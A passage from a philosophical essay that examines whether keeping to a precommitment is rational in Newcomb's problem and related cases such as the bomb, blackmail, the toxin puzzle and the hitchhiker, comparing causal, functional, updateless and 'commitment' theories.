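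The early node is easy to identify when the agent is a program and someone has read its code. Barnett proposes that a policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's way of deciding. For an AI system this is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on paper, and for a person it is some collection of neurons. The code precedes and causes both the forecast and the program's act. But the program didn't choose its original code, so the code is a disposition rather than a decision, and a policy adopted after the inspection comes too late. Barnett holds that in choosing an act, an agent also chooses what kind of agent to have been. This is close to Spohn's suggestion that a player who is informed late was committed all along, and it has the same weakness.

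Yudkowsky and Soares argue more directly that an actual commitment is unnecessary. They say that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had, which saves the cost of the lawyer. MacDermott and colleagues agree about the benefit. Someone who reaches the transparent boxes without a commitment, and acts as she wishes she had committed to act, will leave with the million 99% of the time, because the predictor will have foreseen it.

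Barnett gives a counterexample to the general principle. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you registered last year, you get $100 off, so joining leaves you $50 better off. If you didn't register, joining leaves you $50 worse off. You can't remember whether you did, and you think the probability is *p*:

Joining: *p* × $50 − (1 − *p*) × $50

You should join only if *p* is at least one half. It would have been rational to register and then join, but that doesn't make it rational to join as though you had registered. The discount depends on what you did last year, whereas Newcomb's million depends on what the predictor expects you to do at the boxes. So acting as if you had committed yourself can replace a real commitment only when the reward depends on a prediction of the later act.

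### The bomb in the box

In the cases so far, an agent who keeps to the policy loses at most $1,000. In a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent would die. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking the left one sets off a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and taking the right one, which is empty, costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because he expected you to take the right one. He would have put no bomb there if he had expected you to take the left. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later prediction.

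As commenters noticed, MacAskill doesn't say what the predictor imagined you would see. If he forecast what you would do with no bomb in view, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when it holds a bomb, and nobody needs to burn. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), which proposes to read these theories as accounts of commitment, removes the ambiguity by having him forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb. The policies for that situation then compare as follows:

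Take the left box: one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death

Take the right box: an almost certain loss of $100

A policy of taking the left box has the higher value unless you consider your death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Functional and updateless decision theory therefore recommend taking the left box, even though it contains the bomb.

MacAskill thinks this refutes functional theory. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the best outcome. Schwarz reacts the same way to a milder case, in which paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin. A policy of refusing might have kept the blackmailer away, but he is already here, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". Schwarz calls refusal insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

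Abram Demski, who works on updateless theory, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that a decision problem has to include how people get into it. Almost everyone who would take the left box finds no bomb there and saves $100. Someone with this policy who does find the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational.

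MacAskill also objects that someone who acts on her earlier probabilities would order an avocado sandwich because she once expected to prefer it, even after learning that she likes hummus better. Demski answers that "order whichever I turn out to like" is itself a policy, and a better one than "order avocado whatever happens". This answers the sandwich objection because it shows that updateless agents do respond to what they learn. They differ from agents that update ordinarily only when a forecast or an offer depends on how they would respond.

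The comparison with a gambler is less convincing, because a gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, while the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski's side can say that if she were someone who would back out, she would almost certainly have faced a bomb and paid. That is true of her policy, but she needs to know what to do now that the predictor has made his one mistake.

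Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in a blackmail case of their own. A blackmailer sends a letter threatening to reveal a secret, which would cost the victim $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. He makes the threat only if he expects her to pay, but nine times in 10,000 he wrongly expects this of someone who would refuse. A policy of refusing therefore costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. So she should refuse, even while holding the letter and knowing that he has made a mistake. If he made such mistakes more than once in 1,000 cases, she should pay. Similarly, in the bomb case, if you count your death as a loss of $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker does, you should take the left box only if the predictor errs less than once in 10,000 times. On this view, a plan stops binding if the predictor's error rate, judged in advance, is high enough,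 and seeing that an error has happened makes no difference.

The agent may also be unsure whether she is one of the predictor's simulations, as in Neal's account of near-perfect prediction. Drescher calculates that if the predictor simulates each display of the transparent boxes once, someone looking at them should think it two-thirds likely that she is in a simulation. Even a causal theorist might then take one box, provided she cares about the real player. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique, who favours updateless theory for AI systems, points out that a selfish person looking at the bomb would reason differently. If she is a simulation, she will stop existing whatever she does, and if she is real, the left box will kill her, so she should take the right one. Updateless theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without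 marking anyone in them as "me".

Someone replied in the same discussion that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to the left box before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but said she could still object that she had made no such commitment and had no reason to act as if she had. The commenter admitted to not knowing how to answer her. Someone who had decided on the left box beforehand couldn't make this objection. She also couldn't easily use Spohn's exception for things she could never have imagined, because her policy specified what to do if she saw a bomb.

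## Does the model justify keeping to a plan or only describe it?

Someone who decided on one box before the forecast can still reconsider when she stands in front of the boxes. Spohn's early graph shows why her decision was worth making. It also justifies keeping to the plan if it shows that taking one box is rational once she faces the boxes. But it may just assume an agent who won't decide again and give her expected winnings, in which case it only describes someone who keeps to the plan. We can test this by giving her a second decision and checking whether causal decision theory still recommends one box.

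### Adding a late decision

Spohn doesn't run this test. The calculation is an addition to his argument, using his kind of graph, the usual prizes and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. A late decision now comes between the early one and the act:

Early decision → late decision → choice of boxes → money

People tend to do what they have decided to do, so the early decision influences the late one without determining it. What the agent can expect depends on what the predictor responds to. He might read only her early decision, as the toxin scanner does, or he might foresee her final act, including any change of mind, because he knows how she behaves when she reconsiders.

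| | He reads the early decision | He foresees the final act |
|---|---|---|
| She decides on one box and keeps to it | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| She decides on one box, then takes both | $901,000 | $101,000 |
| She never decides on one box, and takes both | $101,000 | $101,000 |

If the predictor reads only the early decision, an agent who abandons it at the last minute has a 90% chance of a full box and also gets the $1,000. If he foresees her final act, he usually leaves the box empty, and she does no better than someone who never made the decision.

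Now consider her late decision. Let *p* be her probability that the opaque box is full:

Keep to one box: *p* × $1,000,000

Take both: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better with either predictor. With the one who foresees acts, the apparent $799,000 gain from keeping to the decision comes from comparing people who keep to their decisions with people who don't. Her late decision can't influence a forecast the predictor has already made. An evidential theorist who didn't know her own tendencies could treat the late decision as evidence of that forecast. Spohn can't, because he wants to reach his verdict within causal decision theory.

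Under causal decision theory, the agent should take one box if the early decision is her only one, and both boxes if she has a late decision to make. Spohn's case for taking one box therefore depends on leaving the late decision out of the model.

The toxin puzzle gives the same result. With Spohn's prize and a 95% accurate scanner, deciding to drink and then drinking is worth $8,500, deciding to drink and then refusing is worth $9,500, and never deciding to drink is worth $500. Greene argues that the puzzle is no special problem for people who always choose what is best at the time, because the reward depends only on the intention. They should choose to have the intention before midnight, if they can, and choose to discard it afterwards. He contrasts this with a version in which you get the million if someone reliably predicts at midnight that you *will* drink. In that version, people who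 would refuse the toxin lose the million because of what they would choose.

Greene thinks the second kind of case, in which the predictor foresees acts, is much more common. A driver who finds a hitchhiker in the desert cares about what the man now believes or intends only as evidence of whether he will pay on reaching town. If the driver expects him to change his mind, a sincere intention to pay won't get him a lift. If most real predictors are like this, an agent could not expect to profit from changing her mind.

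### Decisions you expect to revise

Spohn has a good reply to the agent who hopes for $901,000 by settling on one box tonight and taking both tomorrow. If she foresees a second decision about the same act, he says, she "grants that the first decision is none". She has already settled on taking both, and a predictor who reads decisions will find that out.

Greene gives an everyday example, although for a different purpose. You usually run four laps of the park, but today you can't face it, so you make a deal with yourself to run only three. The deal gets you out of the house only if you believe you will stop after three. If you expect to decide after the third lap that you may as well run another, you are facing the usual four and you stay at home. You are both the predictor and the person whose behaviour you predict, so a resolution that you expect to drop doesn't work.

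This explains why you can't plan to change your mind, but not what you should do if the question comes up anyway. Suppose you believed in the deal and have now run three laps. A fourth would still do you good, and stopping won't help get you out of the house, because you are already out.

Spohn's example of the broken engagement shows that people sometimes decide twice about the same act. An agent who thinks again at the boxes needs a new graph that begins with the late decision. Spohn counts an agent's past acts among the things that have already happened, and her past decisions presumably belong there too. Under the new graph, she should take both boxes. The early graph therefore gives us no argument to offer someone who has reopened the question. Spohn could say that she shouldn't have reopened it, but he would need a rule about when people may reconsider, and the graph doesn't contain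 one.

He also makes being decided very demanding. It "even forbids the thought that one might perhaps reconsider", and few people could honestly say that they never have that thought. Suppose that there is a probability *k* that the agent will think again and take both boxes. Her early resolution is then worth:

If he reads the early decision: $900,000 + *k* × $1,000

If he foresees the final act: $900,000 − *k* × $799,000

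If *k* is 10%, these come to $900,100 and $820,100. So a resolution she might drop is still worth far more than no resolution, even if Spohn wouldn't call it a decision. But its value depends on *k*, which is a fact about how she tends to behave. When Spohn draws the graph without a late node, he sets *k* to zero.

That is correct for some agents. A computer program might work out its answer before the forecast, store it, and look it up at the boxes. Spohn's graph describes this program completely, and we can say that the program chose well when it stored the answer, but it has no choice left to make at the boxes.

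Spohn's graph justifies the early decision, so an agent who can decide on one box before the forecast should do so. But we need a further argument to show that she should also *take* one box if she is free to reconsider.

### From a useful disposition to a rational act

That step is often an inference like this:

It is best to be someone who takes one box.

So it is rational to take one box.

Some arguments for keeping to a plan first evaluate ways of deliberating and then evaluate acts. Andreou distinguishes these from arguments that it is rational not to reconsider. Gauthier defends the first kind of argument by arguing that an act is rational if the best way of deliberating selects it.

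Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the inference is invalid. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, then begs the robber to go ahead, because he loves his children. The robber sees that threats can no longer influence the man and so has no reason to carry them out. Parfit called this "rational irrationality" because it was rational for the man to take the drug, as the best way to protect his family, but what he says and does under its influence is still irrational, however useful it is.

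A defender of Gauthier can answer that the drug stops the man from deliberating, so his ravings don't come from any way of deliberating. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts another of Parfit's cases, which is harder to dismiss this way. Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and he makes this equally obvious. Tom sees the change and leaves him alone, until one day he mistakenly makes the threat again. Joe ignores it, and they both die.

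Taking the pill was a good idea because it should have kept Joe safe, but Chappell concludes that ignoring the last threat was disastrously foolish. Gauthier's early view implies that ignoring the threat was rational, though the test he adopted in 1994 doesn't. Joe could see that ignoring it would leave him worse off than if he had never become a threat-ignorer, so under the later test, he could rationally shine the shoes.

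The one-boxer differs from the agents in Parfit's cases because her disposition has very probably made her rich, and acting on it costs her only a small part of what she gained. The cases therefore don't prove that one-boxing is irrational. But they do show that we can't infer that an act is rational just because it comes from a useful disposition, so a defender of one-boxing has to say what else makes the inference valid in the one-boxer's case.

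Chappell also imagines a demon who tortures people if a brain scan shows that they are rational. Readers objected that such cases are irrelevant, because the demon punishes people for how they think, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. This objection is fair to raise against the demon, but it doesn't apply to Joe, because Tom's decision to leave him alone depends on what Joe would do. Another reader pointed out that Joe needs Tom to believe he will ignore threats, but doesn't need to be irrational. He has to become someone who ignores threats only because Tom is so good at reading him.

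The same distinction matters for a remark by Yudkowsky that Chappell quotes. Yudkowsky imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who envies a one-boxer, Irene, and he thinks a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. Chappell replies that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice, but would like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor examines her and then surprise him by taking both boxes. This is the $901,000 plan, and it works only if the predictor reads her earlier state and misses the surprise. If he foresees acts, only people who will leave the $1,000 behind regularly find the million. Rachel then has to envy something that includes Irene's choice, although she can still truly say that Irene would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes.

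### Why causal theorists aren't rich

One-boxers often challenge two-boxers by asking, if you're so smart, "why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher David Lewis made the question the title of a 1981 paper. His answer, as Greene reports it, is that the riches were reserved for the irrational. When the two-boxers made their choices, "there were no millions to be had." One-boxers end up richer because they had better options. A one-boxer can leave with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 and takes the smaller sum, while a two-boxer who faces an empty opaque box can leave with $1,000 or nothing and takes the $1,000.

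Greene denies that the predictor rewards irrationality. A causal theorist who would suffer terrible guilt if she cheated the driver in the desert would rationally pay him, and he would rescue her. If he expected another causal theorist to keep the money out of irrationality, he would drive on. In both cases he responds to what the theorist will do, whatever her reasons. Greene also rejects the idea, which he finds in Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, that the predictor punishes causal theorists for being unable to bind themselves. They would do well if they could bind themselves, but they would also do well if they could charm the driver into rescuing them whatever he predicted, and nobody concludes that he punishes them for a lack of charm.

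These points count against the complaint that the game is rigged against rational people. But they don't refute Lewis's claim about options, which is true whatever the predictor's motives are. A two-boxer who finds an empty box could not have left with a million by choosing differently at that moment.

His claim is weaker for people who know about the game in advance. If the agent could have decided on one box before the forecast, she had a chance of getting the million. Spohn thinks it must be "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality", and the criticism seems fair in her case. A causal theorist should admit that the agent made a mistake the day before, when she failed to decide on one box, but can still deny that she made another at the boxes.

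### Commitments nobody made

Greene wants a theory that also tells the agent to take one box when she faces the choice. He surveys several theories on which an agent should follow a plan that was best at some earlier time, and sorts them by whether they require her to have committed to the plan.

McClennen's resolute choice requires an actual commitment, which Greene compares to dropping an anchor. The agent later judges her options from the time when she made that commitment. If she first hears about the game when she is already at the boxes, she has made no commitment and should take both.

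Other theories ask only what she would have committed herself to. Meacham, without endorsing it, describes a "cohesive" decision theory, on which an agent follows the strategy that looks best given her initial probabilities. Suppose these are the probabilities she would have if we removed all her evidence. Greene objects that she then doesn't know what day it is, so she can't tell whether the prediction has already happened. Take a hitchhiker with an almost perfect driver and a rescue worth $1,000,000. A strategy of paying helps him only if he is still at a time before the prediction. Let *b* be his initial probability that he is:

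Paying is the better strategy if *b* × $1,000,000 is more than the fare.

With a fare of $1,000, he should pay if *b* is above one in a thousand. With a fare of $600,000, he should refuse if *b* is one half, even though the rescue is still worth much more than the fare. *b* will be small if the prediction comes early in the range of dates he might be living in. Greene finds this dependence on the prediction's date arbitrary.

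In his own theory, inceptive maximization, the agent keeps what she now knows about the problem but judges plans from the beginning. He prefers the beginning of everything to the beginning of her life, because it shouldn't matter whether someone made the prediction just before or just after she was born. He also explains why she can't use just any earlier time. Suppose a psychologist offers you $1,000, having already put $1 million in your account if he predicted that you would refuse it. Before that, a second psychologist had put in $1 billion if she predicted that you would accept it. Both are right 90% of the time:

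| | Judged from the beginning | Judged between the two predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the $1,000 | $900,101,000 | $101,000 |
| Refuse it | $100,900,000 | $900,000 |

A rule that let you judge from either time would require you both to accept and to refuse. Greene says you should accept, because judging from the beginning takes both predictions into account.

Greene's theory evaluates acts. It implies that an agent who thinks again at the boxes should take one box, so adding a late node doesn't change its verdict. But this is because its rule requires her to judge the act from an earlier time, and a causal theorist will ask why she should. Greene answers by analogy with reliabilism in the theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if the method that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. He thinks a choice is similarly rational if the method that produced it tends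 to produce what the agent values, given what she believes.

The comparison also suggests an objection. If you can see that your watch has stopped, you shouldn't believe what it shows, however reliable it has been. An agent at the boxes can likewise see that the usually profitable rule is about to cost her $1,000. Greene could reply that ignoring a stopped watch makes your method more reliable, while making an exception at the boxes makes hers less profitable, because the predictor foresees it. This is true of the method, but it justifies the particular act only if the value of a method settles whether an act is rational, which Parfit denied.

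### Ending up with one box

Schwarz thinks nobody can rationally *decide* to take one box, although "a rational agent might end up one-boxing nonetheless" if she bound herself before the forecast. He compares an agent who is bound in this way to an automaton. He has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind herself.

Schwarz wrote the post after teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates. Few of the one-boxers in his class were evidential theorists. After some discussion, many agreed that they would also take one box if both boxes were transparent, which evidential theory advises against. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the box will contain the million.

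Schwarz then shows how one could get from Spohn's position to functional decision theory. We might first say that people should turn themselves into agents who blindly take one box, then generalise this to agents who blindly do whatever successful agents do in each situation. Finally, we might drop the word "blindly" and say that people should choose an act *because* agents who do well are disposed to perform it. Schwarz counts functional decision theory as a view of this last kind, along with Meacham's cohesive theory and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" theory.

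The last change matters most for the late node. A blind agent makes no decision there, so her one-boxing can't conflict with causal theory. If she chooses deliberately, she does make a late decision, and she needs a reason to use a rule other than the causal one. The success of blind one-boxers doesn't give her that reason, because they succeeded without making a choice at the boxes.

Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge raises another difficulty. In it, a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original game. If all predictors are perfect, a one-boxing disposition gains its owner $999,000 whenever she meets Newcomb's predictor and loses her $1,000,000 whenever she meets the demon. It is worth having only if more than about half of the predictors she might meet are of Newcomb's kind. If the act's rationality depended on the disposition's value, an agent who knew she was facing Newcomb's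 predictor would still have to ask how common such demons are. Functional theorists can avoid this by evaluating her response to each situation separately. But the demon also rewards or punishes people for their response to Newcomb's problem, so these theorists have to explain why he shouldn't count when they evaluate that response.

### Scoring whole theories

Sjölander avoids the inference from dispositions to acts by scoring only the theories that people follow. Decision theorists often declare that one theory does better than another without defining what doing better means. Sjölander's measure is E(*U*(*d*)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone in a population follow theory *d*. In Newcomb's problem, the score is

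$1,000 × P(takes both boxes) + $1,000,000 × (1 − P(predictor expects both)),

with both probabilities taken under that intervention. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time about followers of each theory, the scores are the familiar $900,000 for evidential theory and $101,000 for causal theory. Evidential theory gets this advantage only if the theory that people follow influences the forecast, for example through their eye movements or body language.

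The measure doesn't show whether people are right to take one box. Any theory whose followers all take one box scores the same as evidential theory, assuming the predictor treats both theories' followers alike. That includes a theory on which people should take one box because they dislike transparent containers, and its score wouldn't make that advice sound.

Sjölander also proposes a "personal" decision theory, in which people maximise their own utility instead of the average for their population. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% better off not smoking. Causal theory, as Sjölander defines it, would make everyone smoke, because smoking is better on average. Under personal theory, each person would do whichever is better for them. Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than this one if people's beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects them only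 through their acts. In Newcomb's problem the theory also affects the forecast, so the proof doesn't apply. Personal theory still recommends taking both boxes there, because every individual would get $1,000 more. So in the same model, a policy-maker could do best by teaching people to take one box, while each of them would do best by taking both.

The policy-maker might even prefer a theory that recommends different acts to different people. Sjölander considers theories that make their followers take both boxes with a certain probability. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for everyone who is more likely than not to take only that box. The best theory would then make people take both boxes just under half the time, for an average of almost $1,000,500. Some followers would get $1,000,000 and others $1,001,000. This average measures how well the theory does as a whole, so we can't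 use it to judge which followers acted rationally.

### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, online by July 2026, also separates acts from ways of being. Schmied suggests that functional and updateless theorists have been wrong to present their views as theories of rational choice, and that they have been studying what Schmied describes as cooperating with your past self. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should "force our future selves to be irrational".

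Schmied asks readers to make the "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. A hitchhiker who has made this commitment reaches town and wishes he could keep his $1,000. He thinks paying is "obviously irrational", but he can't imagine doing anything else, and that is why the driver rescued him. Schmied compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, and then getting up even though you don't feel like it. How far people could stick to such commitments is an empirical question. One reader said he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour a past commitment but would not burn to death for one, as the bomb case might require.

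On this account, making the commitment is rational, but one-boxing when the time comes is explicitly not. The late-node test implies something close to this about Spohn's graph, except that Spohn calls the later act rational too. The account also gives the agent no new argument for one-boxing if she reconsiders. If she has come to care about loyalty to her past self, she may want to keep to the plan for its own sake, and causal theory can count that as one of her preferences. If she cares only about money, keeping to the plan out of habit will cost her $1,000.

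Schmied says that the great commitment is good by definition, but some readers disagreed, and one pointed out that we can always imagine a situation that punishes people for having made it. Yudkowsky objected in the replies on Schmied's site that a causal theorist's commitment would not turn her into a functional decision theorist. She would adopt what he calls "Son-of-CDT", the theory that a causal agent would choose for itself, and she would lose to agents who had committed earlier. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell the two theories apart. That may be true in practice, but a causal theorist, like the program that switched at 7:00, has no reason to extend her commitment to forecasts made before it, and Newcomb's problem usually includes such a forecast.

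Schmied doesn't accept commitment theory as the final answer, and offers it mainly to make the recommendations of functional theory easier to believe. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thinks it is too early to concede that we should make our future selves irrational. He thinks we would first have to rule out a better account of rationality, on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments.

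The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar view in the replies. He thinks causal theory is right about which act is rational, and functional theory is right about which algorithm for making decisions is rational. But he thinks that in Newcomb problems the rational algorithm doesn't produce the rational act, though we expect it to. He compares this to the conflict between act utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences, and rule utilitarians, who judge acts by whether they follow the most beneficial rules. On his view, an agent who has reopened the question at the boxes should take both, because she is now asking about an act. This answers her possible complaint that two right answers don't help someone who can only do one thing.
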